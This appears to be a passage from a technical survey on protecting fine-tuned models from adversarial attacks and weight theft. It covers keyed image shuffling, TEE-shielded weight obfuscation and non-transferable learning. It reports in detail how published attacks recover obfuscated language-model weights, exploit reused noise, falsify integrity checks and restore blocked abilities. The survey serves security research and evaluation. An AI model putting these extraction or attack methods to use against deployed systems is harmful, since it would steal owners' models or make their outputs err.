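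The last row is Iijima and colleagues' own defense. The system runs all four models, each with a different key, then averages the outputs of three or four of them chosen at random. The output for the same image therefore varies slightly between runs, which disrupts attacks that rely on small improvements. On ImageNet, the defense's accuracy was 79.75 percent on clean images and 66.33 percent under AutoAttack, which includes Square, with changes of up to 4/255. It needs about four times the computation of a single model.

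An attacker could probably defeat the randomness by submitting each image several times and averaging the answers. Four models allow only five possible selections, and if each is equally likely, their average is the same as that of the fixed group, whose accuracy Square reduced to 1.54 percent. The random selection may therefore multiply the number of queries an attack needs without preventing it. The Square attack in this test does not average repeated answers, so the 76.50 percent result does not show whether the defense would withstand an attack that does.

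Using several keys does help if one of them leaks. When the attacker knew one of the four keys, accuracy under a gradient attack was 95.65 percent. It fell to 27.86 percent when the attacker knew two keys and 0.26 percent when the attacker knew all four.

MaungMaung and colleagues tried another form of randomness, choosing at random among five secret patch embeddings for each image. An attacker who prepared one such embedding succeeded on 8.46 percent of the images that the model normally got right. The success rate was 10.93 percent with three embeddings and 14.77 percent with five. These rates are low, but they were still rising at five, the largest number tested. By comparison, Nasr and colleagues used 512 keys in their attack on Magika.

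### Keyed shuffling since 2025

Several recent papers use the same block-wise transformations for privacy. The owner of an image shuffles it before sending it to a cloud service, so that the service can analyze the image without seeing the original. These papers don't consider an attacker who wants to fool the model, and ideally the model behaves exactly as it would on plain images.

*A Privacy-Preserving Semantic-Segmentation Method Using Domain-Adaptation Technique* (2025) gets close to this by transforming the public model's patch embedding with the same key as the images before fine-tuning. This is the exact solution derived above, put to deliberate use. *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (2026) multiplies each patch by a secret matrix instead of shuffling it, and a patch embedding can undo that too, as long as the matrix has an inverse. For privacy,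 undoing the key inside the model recovers the lost accuracy. For a defender worried about attacks from the public base, it would remove the only thing that separates the two models. (Secrets applied to the stored weights themselves raise a similar problem.)

LoRA also has difficulty with accuracy in this setting, as it did with robustness. *Effective Fine-Tuning of Vision Transformers with Low-Rank Adaptation for Privacy-Preserving Image Classification* (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer for CIFAR-10 on images shuffled using patch-sized blocks. Full fine-tuning reached 96.16 percent accuracy, compared with 98.16 percent on plain images. An existing low-rank method did worse on the shuffled images, and a modified version with 0.71 million trainable parameters did better. The paper did not test adversarial attacks, so it is unknown whether the modified version would resist a guessed-key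 surrogate. If it does better because it undoes more of the shuffle, it could be easier to attack using the base model.

*Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation without Key Management* (2026) shuffles each image with its own independent key, in both training and use, so there is no shared key to store or steal. The model therefore has to work with any key. An attacker could choose their own keys and build an equally good surrogate, so no secret would protect the model against adversarial examples.

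Putting the secret inside the network is more relevant to robustness. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) leaves a public vision transformer's weights unchanged and adds a few secret tokens, extra inputs processed alongside the image patches. The defender trains these tokens to keep the model's features nearly the same when an image is altered. Models with the tokens resisted attacks crafted without them and lost almost no accuracy on later tasks. However, anyone with the public model could train tokens the same way, and the paper leaves open how well an attacker could infer the secret ones.

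## Secret weight transformations on partly shielded models

Most of the attackers considered so far lack the derivative's weights because the derivative runs on its owner's servers. But some owners have to install the derivative on hardware that a customer controls, such as a phone. Anyone who controls the device can read its ordinary memory, so unprotected weights would allow a white-box attack. Owners commonly protect the weights by storing them in a secretly altered form and keeping the secret in protected hardware.

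Secret weight transformations are meant to hide the weights without changing the model's outputs, so an attack crafted on the public base works as well as it did before. Three papers from 2026 also show that many of the faster transformations fail to hide the weights, often because an attacker can compare the transformed weights with the public base.

### Splitting the work between trusted and untrusted hardware

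A trusted execution environment (TEE), such as the common Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone, is a part of a processor that shields its code and data from the rest of the device, including the operating system. Running the whole model inside the TEE would be simplest, but is often impractical. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) puts TrustZone's protected memory at 16 to 64 megabytes. A single weight matrix of LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, needs about 224 megabytes in the number format that these protections use. Some graphics processors (GPUs) now have their own protected mode, but these are mostly recent server models.

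Partly shielded systems therefore divide the work. The GPU, which the attacker can observe, multiplies a layer's input by the altered weights. The TEE then corrects the result:

correction(input × altered weights) = input × real weights

This saves time only if the correction takes much less computation than the multiplication.

The main purpose is to prevent model theft. In slides for *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues describe the goal as downgrading an accurate white-box attack to a slower, less accurate black-box one. *MirageNet* (2026) likewise assumes that an attacker who sees only altered weights must copy the model by querying it. A stolen copy would also be an excellent surrogate for crafting adversarial examples.

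### A two-neuron example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons that use ReLU, and one output.

A = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

B = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

output = 3A − B

For the input (2, 1), A is 3 and B is 4, so the output is 5. The output's gradient with respect to the input is 3 × (2, −1) − (1, 2) = (5, −5).

The two neurons can be stored in the opposite order if their output weights are swapped too. The network then computes −4 + 3 × 3 = 5, and the gradient is −(1, 2) + 3 × (2, −1) = (5, −5), both as before. If the output weights stayed at 3 and −1, the network would compute 3 × 4 − 3 = 9, which is wrong. Swapping both preserves the output and gradient for every input, because the network adds up the same terms in a different order. Scaling can also leave them unchanged, for example by doubling both of A's input weights and halving its output weight from 3 to 1.5.

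Secret weight transformations preserve the model's function. On a partly shielded device, the GPU holds the neurons in a secret order, and the TEE can undo it. A thief who copies the stored weights without the secret gets a network that gives wrong answers. But the device still gives the derivative's usual answer to any image submitted in the normal way, including one crafted on the public base. The first-order rule predicts the damage from the input gradients of the base and the derivative, and the transformation changes neither.

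This differs from secret-key pixel shuffling, where the defender retrains the model on shuffled images, so it computes a different function. Partly shielded systems often round the weights to whole numbers, which could change the outputs slightly. The rounding is unlikely to help much, since 8-bit rounding barely reduced transfer in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

### ShadowNet and TransLinkGuard

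ShadowNet (2023) protects convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. It shuffles each layer's filters and multiplies each filter by a random number. The TEE adds noise to the layer's input before sending it to the GPU. After the GPU applies the altered filters, the TEE subtracts the noise's effect and undoes the scaling and shuffling. Nonlinear operations such as ReLU run inside the TEE.

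TransLinkGuard (2024) applies secret permutations to the weights of a transformer. In much of each layer, the permutations in neighboring matrices cancel, so the GPU can work without help. Before the layer's last matrix, however, the TEE has to put the values into a new secret order. The GPU could work out that order if it saw the same values before and after, so the TEE first adds noise. With a for the values, m for the noise, P for the secret permutation and W for the real weights, the GPU computes

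(a + m) × P × (Pᵀ × W) = a × W + m × W

Pᵀ reverses P, so the two cancel. The TEE subtracts m × W and is left with the correct result, a × W.

### How the public base gives the secret away

Randomly permuted, 768 neurons have far too many possible orders for an attacker to try them all. But if the model was fine-tuned from a public base model, the attacker already knows roughly what the neurons' weights are.

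Suppose two neurons in the public base have the weights (3, 1) and (1, 3), and fine-tuning changes them slightly to (3.1, 1.0) and (0.9, 3.1). The owner doubles the weights and swaps the neurons, so the device stores (1.8, 6.2) and (6.2, 2.0). The first stored vector has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with (1, 3) and 0.57 with (3, 1), so an attacker can match it to the second neuron. This works because scaling doesn't change a vector's direction and shuffling changes only its position. The match is usually clearer in a real model, where each neuron has hundreds of weights and unrelated vectors rarely point the same way.

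*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack based on this idea, called ArrowMatch, and showed that five widely used schemes preserve the vector directions it relies on. After pairing the vectors, ArrowMatch estimates their lengths by training on answers from the protected model.

### ArrowCloak and its failure

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a defense, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions. The owner combines a layer's weight vectors into a single secret mask vector v, then adds a different multiple of it to each weight vector w:

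stored vector = p × w + q × v

The numbers p and q are secret and differ from vector to vector, and the owner shuffles the results. The correction is simple because the TEE multiplies the input by only one extra vector. Wang and colleagues report that ArrowCloak reduced total overhead on Intel SGX hardware by a factor of 2.83 compared with shielding the whole model. It also reduced ArrowMatch's success to about the level of an attack without the weights.

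In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues showed in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that reusing the mask vector makes ArrowCloak insecure. Suppose, for simplicity, that the mask changes only the third weight of each vector. The base model has the vectors (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2), and the device stores a masked version of the first, (3.1, 1.0, 52). Its cosine similarity is 0.59 with the correct vector and 0.56 with the wrong one, so comparing directions barely helps the attacker tell them apart. But if the attacker ignores the third weight, the similarities become 1.00 and 0.59.

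In a real layer, the mask can point in any direction, but the direction is the same for every vector. The stored vectors therefore vary much more along that direction than along any other, and the attacker can find it from the stored weights alone, even if the vectors are shuffled. In the three classification models that Liu and colleagues tested, the estimated direction was off by at most 0.032 degrees.

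The attack requires the altered weights and the exact public base, but no queries, training data or flaw in the TEE. The table shows its results for the four models with a standard measure of performance. The segmentation scores are Dice scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Model and task | Vectors paired correctly | Original model's score | Recovered model's score | Agreement between the two |
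|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, photographs in 100 classes | 99.95% | 92.37 | 90.78 | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, sentiment of sentences | 100% | 91.63 | 91.86 | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, sentiment of sentences | 100% | 90.83 | 91.06 | 97.94% |
| ViT, segmentation of medical images | 99.92% | 89.61 | 87.58 | 98.35% |

The attack also paired all the vectors, to within rounding, in two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. The recovered models' images had the same main subjects but differed in details. The whole attack took about 12 seconds for BERT-base on a machine with one GPU.

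*Game of Arrows* supported ArrowCloak with an argument based on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret from many slightly wrong linear equations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Cryptographers believe this problem is very hard. The paper showed that the equations for breaking ArrowCloak can be written to look like LWE. Liu and colleagues point out that a proof of security would have to show the reverse, that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. They also found an error in how the argument converts weights to whole numbers, and noted that LWE requires random equations, while ArrowCloak's equations all depend on the same private weights.

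An obvious fix is to use more mask vectors. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, whose weight vectors have 768 dimensions. The last column compares the amount of arithmetic the TEE does for its correction with the amount it would do if it ran all the protected multiplications itself.

| Mask vectors | Vectors paired correctly | Agreement with the original model | TEE's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
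| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 mask vectors, the recovered model agrees with the original on about half the inputs, which is chance level for this two-class task. The attacker still finds the secret order but can no longer separate enough of the private weights from the mask. However, with that many vectors, the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU.

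### Noise that the TEE uses again

In February 2026, Saini and colleagues found another weakness, which doesn't depend on having a public base. In systems like TransLinkGuard, which use noise m, the TEE must calculate m × W before subtracting it. That calculation takes as much work as the multiplication the GPU was supposed to do for the TEE.

On LLaMA-3 8B with a 128-token prompt, fresh noise delayed the first word of the answer by 187 seconds. A more practical method, preparing a few noise vectors and their effects in advance and then mixing them in random proportions each time, reduced the delay to 3.61 seconds.

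The TEE's mixtures all lie in the small space spanned by the prepared vectors, no matter how many it makes. With ten prepared vectors, an attacker who sees slightly more than ten samples of the noise knows that whole space and can filter the noise out, which reveals the secret permutation. In Saini and colleagues' tests, the attack always failed when it had fewer samples than prepared vectors and always succeeded once it had enough.

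| Model | Time to recover one layer's secrets |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 100.7 minutes |

At that rate, all 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours on a single processor thread. The recovered model scored 82.34 percent on GSM8K, a set of math problems, matching the original. It also ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18, because it no longer needed the TEE.

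Preparing more noise vectors only lengthens the attack in proportion to their number, and a TEE with 128 megabytes can hold at most about 56 per layer of this model. Using a random selection of them each time doesn't help much, because the attacker collects more samples.

The attacker must be able to feed chosen values into the TEE's masking step, which is plausible for someone who controls the rest of the device. Saini and colleagues attacked a simulation of the protocol, not the original TransLinkGuard software. They argue that TransLinkGuard would need noise prepared in advance to run large models at a practical speed, so a version that generated fresh noise would resist this attack but be very slow.

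Some systems, including Soter and TSQP, also use prepared vectors to check that the GPU's results are correct. The TEE mixes the real data with test inputs whose correct outputs it already knows. Saini and colleagues showed that an attacker can identify the test inputs, return the correct outputs for them and falsify the outputs for the real data. An attacker with that much control over the device can make the model err without an adversarial example.

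### Which alterations can be secure

In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, examined the whole family of schemes (this is not the Gen-AF team). They showed that seven published schemes alter each weight matrix W using only four operations, and that any efficient combination of the four can be written as

altered weights = (W + S + L) × D × P

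S is a sparse mask, which changes only a few weights. L is a low-rank mask, which adds multiples of a few shared vectors (ArrowCloak uses just one). D scales the columns and P shuffles them. None of these operations fully hides the directions of the original columns, so Zhou and colleagues could design one attack, Collapse, for the entire family.

The tests cover ten combinations of model and task, using four models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker has the public base model and queries the device to get labels for up to 1 percent of the task's data. The table gives the average accuracy of the attacker's copy.

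| Scheme | Operations | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | 90.54% |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 90.63% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffling | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, scaling, shuffling | 90.33% |
| All four operations | All of the above | 89.97% |
| Attacker ignores the altered weights | None | 62.51% |
| Attacker has the real weights | None | 91.11% |

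Combining all four operations was barely better than using one. Changing the secret regularly, normally good practice, can also weaken the defense. Each change gives the attacker another altered copy of the same weights, and Collapse compares at least four such copies to remove low-rank masks that change between them.

An entirely random mask would hide the weights well, but correcting for it would take as much computation as the original multiplication. Zhou and colleagues propose a compromise that makes each stored column a combination of two original columns, and does the same to the rows. Against Collapse, this reduced the copy's accuracy to 62.23 percent on average, about what the attacker could achieve without the altered weights. One BERT-base block took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. Most of the 903 milliseconds went to the protection itself, since the GPU's calculations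 took only about 5.

Zhou and colleagues state that they did not design an attack against the new scheme and do not claim that it is secure in general. ArrowCloak also did well against the attack it was designed to stop, but was broken after about a year. The new scheme's results also vary around the average. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on a sentiment task, the copy reached 66.94 percent, compared with 51.17 percent without the altered weights, although the second figure comes from a single run and the gap may be partly due to chance.

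### The designers' replies

Designers have mostly responded to these attacks with new schemes. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found a statistical weakness in earlier schemes and proposed changing every weight with a low-rank mask. It reports that the protected model took on average 1.49 times as long as normal to run, compared with 112 times for running the model entirely in the TEE, and lost no accuracy. It also reports that the mask kept thieves from making a useful copy, but Collapse later recovered models protected by this type of mask almost completely.

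In *SLIM* (2026), Wang, Guan and colleagues accept that existing schemes with security guarantees are slow and that fast ones are insecure, and they propose a framework meant to be both secure and fast. Given how earlier schemes have fared, it would be sensible not to rely on it until independent researchers have tried to break it.

Another approach is to keep all the private weights inside the TEE, so that the GPU holds none for an attacker to recover. If the derivative is the public base plus small LoRA matrices, the GPU can run the base openly while the TEE runs the additions. The two processors must then communicate constantly, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce in *AegisGuard* by shielding only the additions most useful to a thief. But the attacker can see exactly which base to use, and LoRA derivatives did very badly against base-surrogate attacks in Zheng and colleagues'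 tests.

A secret transformation can still protect the weights if the TEE has enough capacity to use fresh, unstructured masks, perhaps because the model is small, or if the model has no close public relative. When Liu and colleagues gave their attack a GPT-2 model that other researchers had trained independently, it paired only 0.09 percent of the vectors correctly, and the recovered model did little better than guessing. Hiding which public base the owner used is much less effective, because the attacker can try several and see which one matches. The correct GPT-2 base scored 0.805 on Liu and colleagues' measure of fit, and the unrelated one scored 0.009. Training new weights from scratch, as in Renofeation, would probably prevent matching but would not stop the attack on reused noise.

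### Stolen weights and adversarial examples

The main experiments in the three 2026 papers measure how well the attacker's copy performs the original's task, but not whether adversarial examples crafted on the copy fool the original. It is fairly clear that they would in Saini and colleagues' attack, because an exact copy gives the attacker the original's input gradients. Liu and colleagues' copies should be nearly as useful, since they recover most of the private weights and usually give the same answers as the original. Zhou and colleagues' copies are harder to judge because the attacker fine-tunes them further, and two models can be equally accurate but have different gradients.

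How much a copy of the derivative adds to the base-surrogate attack depends on the derivative's other defenses. If it has none, a copy adds little. Hu and colleagues' attacks on the segmentation model SAN did at least as much damage when crafted on CLIP as with SAN's own weights, so hiding those weights would have achieved almost nothing. A copy would add much more against PubDef, which resisted most transferred attacks on CIFAR-10 but failed completely under a white-box attack. If its owner installed such a model on customers' devices, nearly all of its robustness would depend on the weights staying secret. A copy would add less against TransferBreaker than against PubDef, because TransferBreaker also makes the derivative less sensitive.

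An adversarially fine-tuned model might be somewhat harder to steal. Adversarial fine-tuning moved CLIP's weights farther from the original than ordinary fine-tuning did, and matching depends on the two staying close. But Liu and colleagues paired 99.95 percent of ViT-B/16's vectors after ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, so matching seems able to tolerate much more change.

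## Non-transferable learning

Non-transferable learning trains a model to work on one kind of data and fail on others, which limits what anyone holding the model can do with it. Secret weight transformations, by contrast, are meant to stop a thief from copying the model. The name refers to transfer of the model's abilities to other kinds of data, not transfer of attacks between models. There is little reason to expect the method to protect a fine-tuned model from attacks developed on its public base, and some results hint that it could make the fine-tuned model easier to attack.

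### Two meanings of transfer

*Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang and Shu, 2022) uses "transferability" for the ability to acquire knowledge and reuse it on new tasks, as when a network trained on handwritten digits can also read some house numbers. Work on adversarial examples, such as *Defense That Attacks*, uses the same word for adversarial transfer.

Domain transfer is the use of one model on a second kind of data. Blocking it does not necessarily affect adversarial transfer, in which an input altered to fool one model also fools another. For example, a digit classifier that fails on every house number can still share all its base model's weaknesses on handwritten digits, which are the images its users care about.

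### The loss

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, wanted owners to be able to control what data a model works on. One of their examples is a recommendation system that a company trains on adults' data and wants to keep teenagers from using. The defender trains on labeled images from an authorized domain and a blocked one, with

loss = authorized error − min(1, 0.1 × blocked error × separation)

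separation = min(1, 0.1 × MMD)

The authorized error measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the correct labels on authorized images, and lowering it is ordinary training. The blocked error is the same measure on blocked images. The loss subtracts this error, so training raises it.

MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart the model's features are for the two domains. With u and u′ for the features of two authorized images, and v and v′ for those of two blocked images,

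MMD = average of exp(−‖u − u′‖²) − 2 × average of exp(−‖u − v‖²) + average of exp(−‖v − v′‖²)

Each exponential is 1 when two images have identical features and close to 0 when their features are far apart. MMD is therefore 0 when the two domains have the same distribution of features, and approaches 2 when each domain forms a tight cluster far from the other. (The experiments used five such measures with different widths.)

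Suppose each image has a single feature, with the value 0 for every authorized image and 0.5 for every blocked one. Then MMD is 1 − 2 × 0.78 + 1 = 0.44. If training moves the blocked images' feature to 2, MMD rises to 1.96. The table shows the loss at four possible stages of training, with the authorized error fixed at 0.1.

| Model's behavior on blocked images | Blocked error | MMD | Amount subtracted | Loss |
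|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right, similar features | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.002 | 0.098 |
| Wrong, similar features | 20 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Wrong, distant features | 20 | 1.96 | 0.39 | −0.29 |
| Extremely wrong, distant features | 100 | 1.96 | 1 (limited from 1.96) | −0.9 |

Multiplying the blocked error by the separation rewards the model most when it is wrong on blocked images and their features are far from those of authorized images. Wang and colleagues worried that training with the blocked error alone might change only the final classifier, which someone with a few labeled images could easily retrain. The limit of 1 keeps the blocked domain from dominating training, because once the limit is reached, further mistakes on blocked images bring no extra reward and the model can improve only by reducing the authorized error.

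An owner may not know which domains to block. For this case, Wang and colleagues train a generator to make altered versions of the authorized images, at several distances from the originals, and use these as the blocked domain.

### Accuracy on the authorized domain

Wang and colleagues tested the method on five sets of digit images, authorizing one set and blocking another. The table shows accuracy in percent. Each figure in the blocked columns is an average of the paper's individual results for the other four sets. Random guessing would score about 10 percent.

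| Authorized set | Authorized, ordinary training | Authorized, non-transferable | Blocked, ordinary training | Blocked, non-transferable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten) | 98.9 | 97.9 | 53.2 | 11.6 |
| USPS (from envelopes) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 45.1 | 9.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.5 | 88.4 | 52.7 | 11.4 |
| MNIST-M (MNIST on varied backgrounds) | 91.3 | 89.2 | 67.6 | 13.7 |
| SYN-D (synthetic) | 97.2 | 96.1 | 52.0 | 9.6 |

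The method removed nearly all ability on the blocked sets and lowered accuracy on the authorized one by only one or two points. When generated images served as the blocked domain, the drop in authorized accuracy was similar, but the blocking was less complete. The SYN-D model, for instance, still classified 39.2 percent of MNIST digits correctly.

Non-transferable learning can reduce accuracy on authorized data much more on harder tasks. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) surveys the field and tests five methods on nine image datasets. (This is a different Hong from the one who proposed similarity unpairing.) Average accuracy on authorized data was 83.0 percent with ordinary training. With the five methods it ranged from 69.6 to 79.0 percent, and the original method averaged 76.3 percent. On DomainNet, a difficult dataset with six domains, the original method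 cut accuracy on authorized data from 45.6 to 7.6 percent. Accuracy there was 33.3 percent with H-NTL, a later method designed to separate an image's content from its style.

Training uses as many blocked images as authorized ones, so each pass takes roughly twice the computation. The finished model runs no slower.

### Attacks that restore the blocked ability

Wang and colleagues tried six existing methods for removing watermarks from models. Most of these methods fine-tuned the network on 30 percent of its training data, and none of the six restored the blocked ability. Hong, Shen and Liu (2024), in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, later restored it using 10 percent of the authorized data and no blocked data.

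A non-transferable model tends to put all images from the blocked domain in one class with high confidence, and it often does the same with authorized images that have noise added. The TransNTL attack exploits this by using noisy authorized images in place of images from the blocked domain.

1. The attacker alters the authorized images in various ways, such as adding noise or blur.
2. The attacker finds the alteration that changes the model's answers most.
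3. The attacker fine-tunes the model to give the same answers on the altered images as on the originals, while still labeling the originals correctly.

TransNTL also favors weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss, which helps the repair work on new images. With CIFAR-10 authorized and STL10 blocked, it raised the STL10 accuracy of a model trained with the original method from 10.1 to 49.7 percent and lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 1.6 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images left STL10 accuracy at 10.1 percent.

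The 2025 benchmark repeated the TransNTL attack and added 14 others, including some that use images from the blocked domain. The table gives accuracy on the blocked domain for CIFAR-10 and STL10 under the most successful attack of each kind. An ordinary model scored 65.7 percent.

| Method | Before any attack | Attacker has authorized images | Attacker has labeled blocked images | Attacker has unlabeled blocked images |
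|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 9.9 | 44.3 | 37.8 | 52.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 61.0 | 15.9 | 63.8 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 63.7 | 53.3 | 42.1 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 60.1 | 72.9 | 56.7 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 60.6 | 58.4 | 43.6 |

No method resisted all three kinds of attacker. The original method and CUTI-domain did best against attackers who had labeled blocked images, partly because fine-tuning on those images ruined the whole model. These attackers could instead fine-tune a public base model, so the results for the other two kinds of attacker matter more.

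An attacker doesn't need to change the weights. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (2025) presents an attack that alters blocked images until the model treats them as authorized, while keeping the content that identifies their class. The attack raised accuracy on blocked data by up to 55.7 points using 1 percent of the authorized images. It also uses unlabeled images from the blocked domain, but these are the images the attacker wants to classify.

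### Proposed repairs

Hong, Shen and Liu proposed a repair for CUTI-domain, which blocks unauthorized images and versions of them restyled to look authorized. The repair adds a training penalty when the model answers differently on altered and unaltered authorized images. This removes the odd behavior that the TransNTL attack relies on. With CIFAR-10 authorized, accuracy on blocked images after the attack was 10.0 percent with the repair and 62.3 percent without it. On VisDA, a set of synthetic and real images, the repair lowered this accuracy only from 31.2 to 23.6 percent. These tests used the attack that the repair was designed to stop, so a different attack might do better.

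During training, SOPHON simulates several steps of an attacker's fine-tuning and makes the model perform badly after each step. Even so, it had the highest blocked accuracy in the benchmark after fine-tuning on labeled images. Hong and colleagues note that SOPHON needs a very large number of training epochs and may still fail against kinds of fine-tuning that it didn't simulate. ArchLock searches for network architectures that are hard to adapt to the blocked task, but this is of little use to the owner of a derivative because its architecture comes from the base model.

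### Whether it could stop a base-surrogate attack

The non-transferable learning loss uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare one model's features on two domains. It includes neither the base model nor any input gradient, so any change in the direction of the model's input gradient would be a side effect. Similarity unpairing, by contrast, directly penalizes input gradients that align with the base model's.

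A model can have a very low loss without being protected. Suppose an owner takes an ordinary derivative and adds a check for whether an image belongs to the authorized domain. The model answers as before if the image passes, and produces distant features and a wrong answer if it fails. This model does well on every term of the loss, but on authorized images it has the same input gradient as the undefended derivative. Adversarial examples crafted on the base would work just as well if they pass the check. If they fail it, the model gives a wrong answer, which also counts as success for an untargeted attack.

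Tests with noisy images suggest this concern is real. Hong, Shen and Liu trained models to work on MNIST, the authorized data, but not on MNIST-M, then added random noise to the MNIST digits. With weak noise, the non-transferable models were nearly as accurate as the ordinary one. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the ordinary model was still 95.6 percent accurate, compared with 66.1 percent for the original method and 9.1 percent for CUTI-domain. Noise that strong is far from a subtle adversarial change, and random noise is weak evidence of how the models would handle the worst change an attacker could choose. But the non-transferable models seem to work in a narrower region around the authorized images than the ordinary model does.

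The closest direct evidence comes from Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), who ran white-box projected gradient descent on non-transferable models in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*. The attack easily changed the predicted labels of authorized images but rarely those of blocked images. The apparent robustness on blocked images does not help a defender, because the model just keeps giving the same wrong answer. The fragility on authorized images suggests that the training does not shrink the input gradient enough to protect them, though it could still make the gradient point in a different direction from the base model's.

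The same study found that non-transferable learning also indirectly hinders an attack in which someone without suitable data tries to copy a model. The attacker generates fake images and trains a new network on the model's answers to them. When the model is non-transferable, the generator drifts toward images like the blocked ones, and the copy learns mostly nonsense. This could make it harder to build a surrogate from the derivative, but an attacker who has downloaded the base model already has one.

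The protection against copying is also fragile. Hong, Chen and colleagues attacked each fake image and trained the copy only on those whose labels changed easily, since these were more likely to resemble authorized data. With SVHN authorized and CIFAR-10 blocked, this raised one copy's accuracy on SVHN from 6.4 to 91.3 percent. They had the protected model's weights, so the method would be harder to use for an attacker who could only query the model.

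Wang and colleagues also describe a version that works only on images carrying an authorization patch, a faint pattern that brightens the red value of most pixels. The patch would do much less to stop an attack than the secret key in pixel shuffling. Shuffling rearranges the attacker's change to an image, but if the owner's system adds the same pattern to every submitted image, that change reaches the network almost intact.

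The repair for CUTI-domain is more promising than non-transferable learning because it trains the model to ignore changes to authorized images. Hong, Shen and Liu list adversarial noise as one possible change. With adversarial noise, the repair would resemble PMG-AFT's penalty on output differences and could shrink the input gradient. A defender could use such a penalty without blocking any domain.

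No one seems to have published a test of the base-surrogate attack on non-transferable models. Such a test would take fairly little work, since Wang and colleagues already used a public base, starting their networks from public ImageNet weights.

1. Fine-tune one public base with ordinary training and with non-transferable learning, using the same authorized images and several random seeds. As a control, train a third set of models on both domains with correct labels, to separate the effect of blocking from that of extra data.
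2. Craft multi-step adversarial examples on the base from authorized test images that all the models classify correctly. Leave out blocked images, where a constant wrong answer would look like robustness.
3. Repeat the attack with a same-recipe surrogate and with each derivative's own weights.
4. Measure the size of each derivative's input gradient and its cosine similarity with the base's.

If the non-transferable models resisted the white-box attack, that would suggest that training had shrunk the gradients as well as changing their direction. Existing results make it more likely that these models would resist the attack no better than ordinary derivatives, and perhaps somewhat worse.

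## What an attacker gains from knowing the defense

A defender who tests a derivative only with attacks from the public base assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the defense. Critics of such tests argue that a serious attacker would learn of it and train a surrogate with the same recipe. Attacks from such a surrogate raised TransferBreaker's word error rate to about 1.8 times its level under the base attack. In the Magika study, copying similarity unpairing removed much of its protection.

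In their analysis of Base-AFT, Nafez and colleagues say that training on attacks from the base model concentrates the fine-tuned model's robustness on the directions in which the base is most vulnerable. Critics object to this property. An attacker can train a surrogate the same way, which can help them find the directions that the training neglected.

### Rules for testing against an informed attacker

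Most of the critics' rules come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, in which Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses from a 2018 conference. Seven worked by denying the attacker a useful gradient. The researchers broke six of those completely and the other partly.

They accept that a defender may keep some things secret, including the weights, but say that a convincing test should at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can query the model. An attacker needs the training algorithm to train a surrogate with the same recipe. By this standard, the main tests of Renofeation and Gen-AF give the attacker too little knowledge, and those of TransferBreaker don't let the attacker query the model.

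An adaptive attack, as they define it, is designed after the defense is final. If the defender changes the defense, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and the attacker has to design a new one. For a derivative, the attacker has to train a new surrogate for each version of the defense.

They also recommend counting an input as lost if any of several attacks succeeds on it. Suppose an attacker has three surrogates, and the attack from each makes the derivative misclassify a different 20 of 100 images. The derivative is 80 percent accurate against any one of these attacks, but only 40 percent accurate against an attacker who can choose the right surrogate for each image. PubDef's main results use the first method.

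A white-box attack should do more damage than a surrogate attack, so comparing the two is a useful check. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defenses, was 80 percent accurate under its designers' white-box attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Adversarial examples from an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced its accuracy to 67 percent, which showed that the white-box attack was too weak. A better white-box attack reduced accuracy to 30 percent.

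The nine defenses that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined all claimed to withstand white-box attacks. They left out a paper that claimed protection only from attackers without the weights, and most defenses for derivatives make the same limited claim. Their success in breaking defenses therefore doesn't show that PubDef or TransferBreaker fails against the attackers it claims to stop, though the rules for testing still apply.

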